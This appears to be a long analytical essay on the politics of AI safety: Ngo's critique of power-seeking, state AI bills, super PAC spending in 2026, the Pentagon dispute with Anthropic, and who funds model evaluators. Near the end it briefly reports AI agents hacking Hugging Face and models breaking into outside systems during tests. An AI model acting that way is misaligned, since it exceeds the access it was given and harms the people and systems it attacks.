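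The engineering argument is better. Ahmed made a related point on Overthink, that engineers can make a plane safe because they know what it is for, while much AI-safety work is too abstract to test that way. Many safety advocates agree that nobody knows how to make a general system safe, so some want to stop the development of such systems. But according to Ahmed, Gebru thinks even calls to stop AI add to the hype, because they describe the systems as immensely powerful.

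### Ngo's case for a more cooperative strategy

Richard Ngo, who shared the community's fears and wanted it to succeed, argued in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (July 2024) that the community was structurally power-seeking, and gave three reasons why he thought it sought power more than most advocacy groups did. First, its members care unusually strongly about results, and anyone who reasons backwards from a desired result will soon notice that power would help. People who think mainly in terms of duties or good character are more likely to find seeking power distasteful. Second, members feel great urgency and responsibility, since many expect the rest of the world to act too late and think somebody must have a central plan. Third, the community concentrates on elites with similar motives, partly because it is young, its subject is abstract, and its founders began that way.

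Ngo then argued that the world defends itself against people who appear to be gathering power. He gave five examples of this backlash:

- criticism of labs that refused to release their models;
- criticism of billionaire philanthropy;
- journalism that treated AI safety as a conspiracy;
- AI ethicists' question about whose values the machines would follow;
- an accelerationist movement that defended open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify.

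Outsiders react this way even when the motives are good, because they cannot see motives and ambitious people can usually justify what they do. Ngo thought the outsiders' suspicion was a sensible policy. He warned that damage to the community's reputation would accumulate and encourage an "us vs them" mentality, though he did not want the community to put avoiding bad publicity above everything else.

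He also expected the stakes to rise. People who took AGI seriously early could invest money and effort that would bring them far more power if AI became as important as they predicted. But as others recognised the value of controlling AI, people who were extremely good at winning power struggles would join in. Strategies that depended on power would therefore have larger possible gains and losses, and become harder to carry out.

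He advised favouring legitimacy and competence. Legitimacy meant informing the public and designing ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated, even after AGI arrived. He reasoned that everyone would eventually take AI seriously but not everyone would be competent, so he advised caring less about whether decision-makers already worried about AI and more about whether they could respond sensibly to a confusing emergency.

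In a later addition, Ngo suggested that the most important practical lesson might be to stop trying to "ensure" that things go well. Someone with that aim will want to control anybody who might spoil the plan. Trying to control people provokes resistance, which makes the planner more worried and more eager for control. He thought people should instead make contributions that would help if the wider world cooperated.

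Altman and Musk's 2015 plan for OpenAI fits this description well, because the rivalry it created with Google made both sides more anxious to win. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 fits it less well, because OpenAI's directors had a legal duty to supervise him and so were not inventing a role for themselves.

### What readers said against him

Some readers on LessWrong thought the essay should disclose that Ngo worked at OpenAI, and he added a disclosure. They argued that OpenAI was seeking far more power than any safety group and would probably benefit if safety advocates had less influence. One reader compared him to a tobacco employee whose advice to anti-smoking campaigners might still be useful. Ngo had acknowledged that AI companies seek power too, but much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to restrain companies like his employer. His job is a reason to check his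 comparisons carefully, but it doesn't affect whether the community recruits students or courts officials, which anyone can verify.

Another reader complained that the term made ordinary behaviour sound sinister. In the reader's example, Alice tells Bob that she is going to a networking event where she might meet someone who can help her find a job in housing policy, and Bob calls it a power-seeking move. This objection only partly applies to Ngo's definition, which is limited to actions that "significantly" increase power. One evening of networking does not qualify, but a programme that places dozens of people in government might. However, Ngo never said how large an increase counts as significant, so critics can easily set the threshold low enough to include any group they dislike.

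Readers also doubted the comparison with other movements. One asked whether Ngo was sure that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, or the Fabian Society, a British socialist one, sought less power. Ngo replied that he had said "most" advocacy groups, and that nobody asks for this much proof of ordinary generalisations. He also added rapid growth to his list of distinguishing features. His claim about most advocacy groups may well be true simply because most of them are small and local.

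In a more careful comparison, Campos and Schiff write that campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented their causes as social problems early on and built mass movements, while the effort against extreme AI risk remained a technical project led by elites. They find the AI effort most similar to the communities that worked on nuclear safety and the open-source internet. Their comparison supports what Ngo wrote about elites, but it doesn't measure how much power any of these groups sought.

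The two sides disagreed more deeply over whether asking a government to act counts as seeking power for oneself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had discussed using a controllable AI to prevent anyone else from building a more dangerous one. Its deliberately crude example was to "melt all the GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. Ngo's supporters thought a private group with that ability would hold power over every government, whatever its intentions. The institute's defenders answered that it had mostly described what somebody ought to do, and that urging the American government to do it gives the speaker hardly any power.

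The defenders are right that holding a power differs from recommending that an elected government hold it, because voters can replace a government. But Ngo replied that most safety regulation would make safety experts the judges of which models are allowed. This objection has some merit, since few other people have the knowledge to judge models, which is why Britain's safety institute hired from the labs.

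Ngo's account of the backlash was also disputed. He thought that the community's hostility to open-source AI had given accelerationists an enemy, which helped turn a group of anonymous Twitter users into a political force. Others answered that people who want the fastest possible progress were bound to fight people who want to slow it down. Both can be true, since conflicting aims don't by themselves produce an organised movement. Another reader cited the Gates Foundation as proof that an organisation can seek great influence without provoking a backlash, although Bill Gates has been the target of many conspiracy theories.

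Ngo's advice to prefer competent officials to worried ones was hard to apply to legislation, because a law needs votes and a competent official who thinks the threat is imaginary won't vote for one. One reader argued that anyone who still dismissed the risk probably lacked an important kind of competence. Ngo answered that people who are good at taking abstract ideas seriously are often bad at acting in complicated, fast-moving situations. His answer is a good warning to the community about its own recruits, but safety advocates would still need allies in office before an emergency, as well as capable people to handle it.

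The most pessimistic reply came later, from a LessWrong reader who reviewed the essay and gave it a score of zero. The reviewer accepted Ngo's facts but thought polarisation was nearly impossible to avoid without a different voting system, because American voters are split into two camps on so many subjects that any prominent issue soon divides them. Safety advocates would have to choose between keeping AI obscure, which makes laws hard to pass, and making it prominent, which makes it partisan. Trump's allies turned on the community in 2025 and 2026, which fits the prediction, though the community might have suffered less if it had made more friends in both parties.

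Ngo had himself moved further towards politics by then. In March 2025 he published a sequel, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*. As the title indicates, he wanted the field to think more about society and politics in its next phase, not only about machines and the people who build them.

### Inside strategy or public campaign?

Other critics complained instead that the community had been too timid. They said its funders had given public campaigns far too little money, to stay on good terms with the labs. These critics wanted fewer private meetings and more protests, advertisements and lobbying for binding laws.

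There is some evidence that campaigners were short of money. Ahmed, who had no sympathy for them, said on Overthink that the people who wanted to stop AI until proper safeguards existed were "not particularly well funded". One advocate counted four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on the teams that made AI-safety grants, and complained that researchers had produced a dozen good policy ideas but had nobody to turn them into bills or argue for them in legislatures. RAND did draft policy, but mainly for the White House.

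The motive is harder to prove. Open Philanthropy had close ties to Anthropic through Moskovitz's shares, Karnofsky's marriage and Luke Muehlhauser's board seat. But grantmakers with research backgrounds may find research easier to judge, and American tax law discourages private foundations from paying for lobbying. Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI policy work, responded to the suspicion by listing staff and grantees who had publicly criticised AI companies. He had to remove two journalists from the list because Open Philanthropy had never funded their publication, but the remaining names still suggest that it did not require silence about the labs. Criticising the funder itself may have been riskier. A commenter in the same discussion guessed that public criticism of Moskovitz could hurt an applicant's chances.

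Muehlhauser also made the best case for the inside strategy of seeking change through access to labs and officials. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he said that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should argue so "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest obstacle was a lack of political will. But he thought public argument would have limited effect while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths. He credited most of the concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked for years "mostly behind-the-scenes". His examples were the government safety institutes, the companies' safety policies, the limits on chip exports and a draft European code of practice.

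That is a better record than the public campaigners had by then. But several of the gains proved easy to reverse, including one of the chip rules and Anthropic's promise to pause. Few voters knew about these measures, so politicians and companies risked little public backlash by weakening them. A public campaign might have made the measures harder to abandon, but if the pessimistic reviewer of Ngo's essay is right, it would also have made them more partisan.

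Critics also accused the funders of neglecting the political right. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it was not a suitable funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. lukeprog replied that other donors had millions of dollars for such work, perhaps tens of millions, and that promising projects were scarcer than money. His critics suspected that projects were scarce because conservatives knew the largest donor might not want to fund them. If so, Good Ventures left its grantees weaker after the 2024 election, when they needed Republican allies.

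The complaints that the community sought too much power and that it campaigned too little can both be true, because a group can spend years acquiring influence over executives and officials while doing little to win over voters. Ngo and the campaigners agreed that the community should talk to the public more, but for different reasons. Ngo hoped that informing people would make the community look less like a faction trying to take control. Campaigners wanted people to demand laws, and Ngo counted most such laws as another form of power-seeking.

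Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes another consequence of neglecting the public. After a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, condemned all violence and intimidation. The article suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because the community had raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. One attack is little evidence for a theory about a whole movement, and a larger movement might also have attracted violent people. But someone who becomes convinced that AI may kill everyone will look for something to do about it, and in 2024 the community mostly offered jobs that few of the people it had frightened were qualified to do.

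## 2022 to 2026: State bills and election money

In May 2022, effective altruists made their first expensive attempt to elect one of their own to Congress. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI policy at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at CSET in Washington, ran in the Democratic primary for a new congressional district in Oregon. He campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded mostly by Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million supporting him. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

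Flynn came second with about 18% of the vote, half the share of the winner, Andrea Salinas. The super PAC spent roughly $800 for each vote he received. The spending became a campaign issue, and rival Democrats jointly protested when a super PAC close to the party's House leaders also spent about $1 million to support him. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed six months later. The campaign is good evidence that people in the movement sought power, but not that they gained any.

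Safety advocates got further with legislators who already held office, first of all in California, where most of the frontier labs are.

### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the youth group Encode Justice, the economic-policy campaign Economic Security California Action, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research charity that Open Philanthropy had funded. Anyone could read and criticise the bill these advocates promoted, whereas RAND had circulated its licensing plan privately in Washington.

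The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

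Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in AI, supported the bill. So did Elon Musk, the actors' union and more than 100 employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Opponents argued that Congress, not one state, should regulate AI, and that a company that publishes its model's weights cannot control how others use them. Some also accused the Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, of a conflict of interest because he had co-founded a company that might have sold safety tests to the labs, and he gave up his stake in it.

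Anthropic asked Wiener to narrow the bill by dropping a proposed state agency and preventing the attorney general from punishing developers before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted much of this, and in August 2024 Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though Anthropic did not fully endorse it.

Both chambers passed the bill by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". Taken literally, his objection supports a broader law, which the companies lobbying him also did not want.

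### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom then asked a panel of academics how the state should regulate frontier AI. Its members included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener used the panel's advice in a second bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed in September 2025. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes had meanwhile got the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act through the legislature. Their version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after they agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

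| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
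| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The two laws kept the disclosure requirements but dropped those that might have stopped a release. SB 53 also kept SB 1047's protection for employees who report dangers. A company can now publish and follow a weak safety plan without breaking either law, although it risks a fine if it ignores the plan.

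Even so, these laws are among the clearest cases in which safety advocates changed what labs must do. Their effect does not depend on a lab's goodwill or on who is president, though Congress could still override them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that December President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Between those two events, the companies' allies began raising money for elections.

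### What donors must disclose

A super PAC has to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes their names. A 501(c)(4) group, a nonprofit that may campaign as long as elections are not its main purpose, generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly. It can also give money to a super PAC, whose filing then lists the nonprofit as the donor but doesn't show where the nonprofit got the money.

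Both sides of the 2026 campaign combined super PACs with nonprofits. Leading the Future, which opposes many state AI rules, is a super PAC with a Democratic affiliate (Think Big), a Republican one (American Mission) and a nonprofit, Build American AI. Public First Action, which wants stronger safeguards, is a nonprofit with three super PACs. It is led by two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart.

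Public First relied on its nonprofit more heavily for election work. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), Public First Action paid nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter of 2026. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the arrangement and pointed out that Build American AI was not its side's main tool for influencing elections. The criticism carries some weight because Transformer takes AI risk seriously. Leading the Future has a transparency problem too. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had paid suppliers through shell companies to hide what they were buying (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules*, 2026).

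Anthropic disclosed two gifts to Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because the group can pay for staff and educational advertising with Anthropic's money and spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Outsiders cannot check how it uses each source of money, because most of the other donors are anonymous.

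### Who raised and spent what

Adding up every committee's receipts overstates the total, because transfers between committees are counted twice. Leading the Future sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, and both the sender and the recipients reported that $20 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on FEC filings, avoids this by counting only the two affiliates' own money, which comes to less than $6 million.

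Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $12.9 million raised by Public First's super PACs and $23.3 million spent, so the list of receipts must be incomplete. Money from the nonprofit Public First Action would fill much of the gap. Some of the money therefore appears twice in the table, first as the nonprofit's income and then as the super PACs' spending.

| Group | Raised | Largest disclosed gifts | Spent on federal races |
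|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's super PACs | $80.8 million | $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman | $37.3 million |
| Build American AI (nonprofit) | Not disclosed | None | Mainly issue advertising |
| Public First Action (nonprofit) | Over $80 million by its own count in June | $40 million from Anthropic, half of it in July | Funds the super PACs in the next row |
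| Public First's super PACs | $12.9 million listed, partly from the nonprofit | About $3.2 million from six people at Anthropic, including $1 million from Amodei | $23.3 million |
| Guardrails Alliance (super PAC and nonprofit) | $11.7 million | AI-industry employees and teachers' unions | At least $1.2 million by mid-October |
| All safety-aligned groups and donors | No total | No total | $48 million, including money in the rows above |

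The last row comes from *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). It includes individuals' donations as well as spending by organised groups, so it should not be added to the other rows. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organisers founded with backing from tech workers, attacks candidates who benefit from the AI industry's money.

Each side has also announced more than the filings confirm. In April 2026 Leading the Future put its total at over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may include gifts to its nonprofit and pledges that were never paid. Public First Action's $80 million total is also self-reported, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about three-quarters of that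 total came from other donors, most of them unnamed.

Safety advocates outspent their opponents in this election, though they often describe themselves as underdogs facing a rich industry. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $44.4 million spent by super PACs that favour regulation and $27.9 million by those on the other side. If Citation Needed's higher figure for Leading the Future is right, the gap is smaller but remains. Donors to the safety side say they were reacting to their opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective-altruism community, told Curi that he stepped in because he feared a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would frighten politicians into silence. His fear was reasonable, but politicians may also be frightened by a safety network that can outspend Andreessen and Horowitz.

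### The Bores primary

When Representative Jerrold Nadler decided to retire, Bores ran for his seat, New York's 12th District in Manhattan. Leading the Future made Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, its first target. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* dates the first payment against him to 10 December 2025, when Hochul had not yet signed his bill.

Leading the Future's early messages attacked the RAISE Act as part of a confusing patchwork of state laws. Its television advertisements soon turned to Bores's former job at Palantir, which mattered more to Manhattan Democrats. Palantir is a data company whose software helps the immigration authorities find people to deport, and the advertisements accused Bores of profiting from that work. He answered that he had quit because of it. Leading the Future was poorly placed to make the accusation, because its own donors included a co-founder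 of Palantir.

By the end of March, the tracker listed about $2.4 million in payments against Bores and less than $500,000 for him. Over the whole race, however, Public First's Democratic affiliate spent $13.2 million promoting him, and Think Big spent $8.2 million opposing him. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on all congressional primaries, $21.3 million of it on this race. Dream NYC, a super PAC funded by staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street, also supported Bores.

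On 23 June Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. It is impossible to know how the primary would have gone without the super PACs. Money alone cannot explain the result, because the side that spent more lost. The attacks may have hurt Bores, particularly as they ran for months before most of the replies, but the advertising may also have helped him by making a little-known assemblyman famous as the man AI billionaires wanted to stop. Lasher was a former aide to Nadler and had his support, and the field included other well-known candidates.

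Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Months later he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Leading the Future had therefore spent $8.2 million and seen one supporter of regulation replaced by another. It might have considered this worthwhile if other politicians had kept quiet about AI, but candidates went on calling for stricter rules. Some of its donors were discouraged. Brockman withdrew his planned second donation, and the investor Ron Conway let it be known that he regretted his first donation.

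Public First spent more on the race than Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent on Flynn, and its candidate, like Flynn, came second.

### The November results

Leading the Future avoided most close races in the general election. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that political groups do this because backing many sure winners lets a super PAC advertise a high success rate and earn some goodwill from people who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

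Leading the Future mostly lost when it took risks. Its largest general-election expense was about $5 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Republicans it backed in close House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

Public First's results were mixed. Gage lists four Democrats it supported who won House seats. Four of its Republicans lost, and Gage lists only one who won, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. In Florida's 25th District, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, supported by Leading the Future, beat Republican Scott Singer, supported by Public First. The simplest explanation for most of these results is that Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and candidates did well or badly along with their parties, whichever AI network had paid for their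 advertisements.

The same caution applies to the groups with perfect records. All five of Guardrails Alliance's targets lost, as did all six candidates opposed by Tomorrow Together, another new super PAC, but most were Republicans in a bad year for their party. The exception is Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom the national swing should have helped. Guardrails Alliance may have made a difference in his race, though other Democrats had warned that attacking members of their own party would help Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

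In one exit poll, 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, concede that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear, since more voters named issues such as corruption and the cost of living. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, so his caution goes against his own interest. Voters who object to data centres' noise and electricity use do not necessarily support incident reports for frontier models.

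One of the winners was Scott Wiener, who took Pelosi's old seat two years after she helped defeat SB 1047. In October, Public First had given $3 million to a super PAC supporting him. He will be only one of 435 representatives, but he knows more than almost any other about writing a law for frontier AI.

### Does Anthropic want rules that burden its rivals?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, Anthropic spreads fear to win rules its competitors cannot afford. When it announced its first gift to Public First Action, Anthropic (2026) answered that good rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency laws should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

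Anthropic has the stronger argument about the laws that exist. The main duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, not to a start-up with ten employees. In practice, those companies are Anthropic and competitors such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can all afford to write a safety plan. Anthropic does gain some advantage, because it has had a published safety policy since 2023 and so had less work to do than a rival without one. But the extra expense is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, and a rival can avoid the disadvantage by being equally careful.

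Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047 also fits poorly with the accusation that it wanted regulation to keep out competitors. That motive should have led it to welcome a new state agency and penalties that could apply before any harm occurred, but Anthropic asked Wiener to remove both. Critics can't easily accuse it of wanting the bill to be both harsher and weaker, though it may still have acted out of self-interest, since most companies prefer light regulation of themselves.

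The charge is stronger against Anthropic's later proposals. In July 2026 the company proposed that governments should be able to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Like the licences in RAND's unused plan, such a power could keep competitors out. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips abroad and action against "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. These measures would mainly hurt Chinese developers, some of which compete with Anthropic on price. There are serious security arguments for them, but here Anthropic's principles and its commercial interests favour the same policies.

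Leading the Future's donors also have a financial interest in AI policy. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, and the Brockmans' fortune depends on OpenAI. A single, lighter federal law would save those companies money. The network argues that such a law would also help the United States stay ahead of China, and that the law's supporters have to work with both parties because any federal law needs 60 votes in the Senate. The network has backed at least one congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, so "against regulation" is too simple a description of its position.

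Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups both camps together. It counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms, and objects that so few people can spend so much to shape how the law will treat them. Public First's supporters can fairly reply that a donor who asks for stricter rules on his own company differs from one who asks for looser ones. But that reply is about the quality of the rules, and the people who will live under them still don't know who gave most of Public First Action's money.

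## 2025 to 2026: The attack on effective altruism and the independence of evaluators

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in an essay that he was both hopeful about AI and afraid of it. David Sacks, then still at the White House, replied in October 2025, treating Clark's fear as an attempt to influence regulators. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state laws that was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei answered a week later that his company agreed with much of the administration's AI policy, would prefer one federal standard, and had backed a Californian law that spared small firms.

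Amodei was right about that law, SB 53, but its details could not refute Sacks's argument. Anyone who accepted the argument could treat a warning about AI as evidence of a scheme without asking whether the warning was true.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

That same month, several nonprofits revealed that OpenAI had served them with subpoenas, legal demands for documents, as part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk. NBC News counted at least seven such groups. One was Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047 under its earlier name. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had brought the papers to his home at dinner time.

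OpenAI suspected that Musk was paying for the campaign against its restructuring. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, pointed out that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and said it was normal to ask who funds a group that joins a lawsuit. That would justify a question about Musk's money, but not a request for Calvin's private messages about SB 53, which he said OpenAI also wanted. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog, the Midas Project, said he would gladly have told OpenAI that he had no money from Musk if it had simply asked. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

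People are entitled to know who pays for political advocacy, and safety groups have not always made that easy. But unlike a disclosure law, which applies to everyone, a subpoena goes only to those a company chooses, and a small charity must pay a lawyer to respond to it. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president had helped start Leading the Future, whose nonprofit arm does not name its donors.

### The Pentagon dispute

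Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Amodei insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

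Nolan and Forlini recount that Hegseth blamed effective altruism by name, saying its "sanctimonious rhetoric" served to "strong arm the United States military into submission". The serious argument behind this is that voters can punish a government for how it fights but cannot remove Amodei, and that a country whose weapons depend on one company's approval has given that company a say in military policy.

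However, Anthropic had only refused to sell on certain terms, and the Pentagon found another supplier the same day. The government had much more power in this dispute. It cancelled the contract and also threatened Anthropic's business with other customers. The Californian court that later called the designation unlawful retaliation objected to that punishment, but the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

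### The campaign of September 2026

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. By September, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk had joined Amodei in calling for slower development, according to Curi and Caputo. Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing how companies might slow down.

Trump rejected the idea, telling Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 14 September that "the whole thing is a hoax", as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian". Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organisations was pushing for rules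 that would handicap the United States.

The memo about the "AI-doom pipeline" reached the White House a week later. Its author complained that effective altruists put "shrimp over families", and listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds without connecting any of them to Amodei. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", the author described Amodei's real ties to his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky.

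The administration's stated reason was that China would take the lead if American companies slowed down. Nolan and Forlini add that officials feared for the stock market, which AI shares had lifted. Officials also disliked Anthropic, which they thought had too many Biden-era liberals, and one told Curi and Caputo that colleagues had advised against a meeting with Trump because "Dario's a little too weird". Some critics had a better economic objection, that safety rules would push aside American companies that favour open-source models, as Hallas (2026) reported in *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*.

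Anthropic mainly replied by distancing itself from the label. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps to write the principles Claude follows, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". This was a weak answer, given who had funded and advised the company. A stronger answer would have been that the movement's ideology cannot explain why Altman and Musk also wanted to slow down, since neither is an effective altruist and both have quarrelled for years with people who are.

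The campaign doesn't seem to have made the public less worried. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and they suggest that hostility to AI grew after the attacks began. The attacks may not have caused the increase, since people had also been reading about AI agents that hacked companies. People who are worried also don't necessarily support a pause or an audit law. But the poll makes it hard to call the fear a fringe belief that one philanthropic movement imposed on the country.

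### Who pays the evaluators?

Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported that friends of Anthropic were backing supposedly neutral organisations. Kevin Bass (2026) had made a fuller case on X a few days earlier. He said that a single pool of Anthropic shares funded both the groups that warn about AI and the group that checks Anthropic's models, and he wanted Congress to investigate.

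He mainly meant METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a third-party evaluator. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a lab's models or review its safety claims. METR became much more important in September, when Amodei promised to let such evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's.

Bass argues that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, owns a large block of Anthropic stock and pays for most of the AI-safety field. Because METR depends on that field's money, Bass concludes, it cannot risk hurting Anthropic.

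Moskovitz, who had also been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, moved the shares to a nonprofit in early 2025. The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name it, according to a New York Times article excerpted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Bass identifies the nonprofit as the Good Ventures Foundation, and says the stake grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and came to make up most of the foundation's portfolio. If he is right, the foundation's tax returns, which US law makes public, should list the shares.

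Coefficient Giving expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026, so $7.7 billion would cover nearly four years of grants at that rate. Moskovitz and Tuna can't spend the money on themselves, but the people who choose and receive the grants would have more money to work with if Anthropic prospers.

The link from that money to METR is much weaker. METR names more than a dozen supporters, and neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is among them. Some of the couple's money could still reach METR through pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, which combine gifts from many people. The named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR also has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office, and it says it has never accepted funding from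 AI companies. It does not list amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much it would lose if any one donor left.

Bass overlooked a closer connection. METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The link is indirect, and Tallinn has doubts about Anthropic, but his money has helped to pay the company's evaluator.

The labs also support METR directly by giving it access to their models and large amounts of free usage, which it relies on for evaluations, research and engineering. Buying the same usage would be expensive, so this is a subsidy, though not in cash.

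Redwood Research, the nonprofit that developed AI control, is far more dependent on Coefficient Giving. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Redwood received $36 million from the grantmaker in November 2025. The grant records list $36,566,000, more than Open Philanthropy gave Redwood in total from 2021 to 2023. OpenAI chose Redwood and METR as the outsiders to examine the Hugging Face hack. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers, as TNW reported in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. METR now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff, so the two organisations are not very independent of each other.

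In that case Redwood had the opposite conflict of interest, and OpenAI hired it anyway. If Redwood's main donor profits from Anthropic, Redwood had a reason to be hard on OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival.

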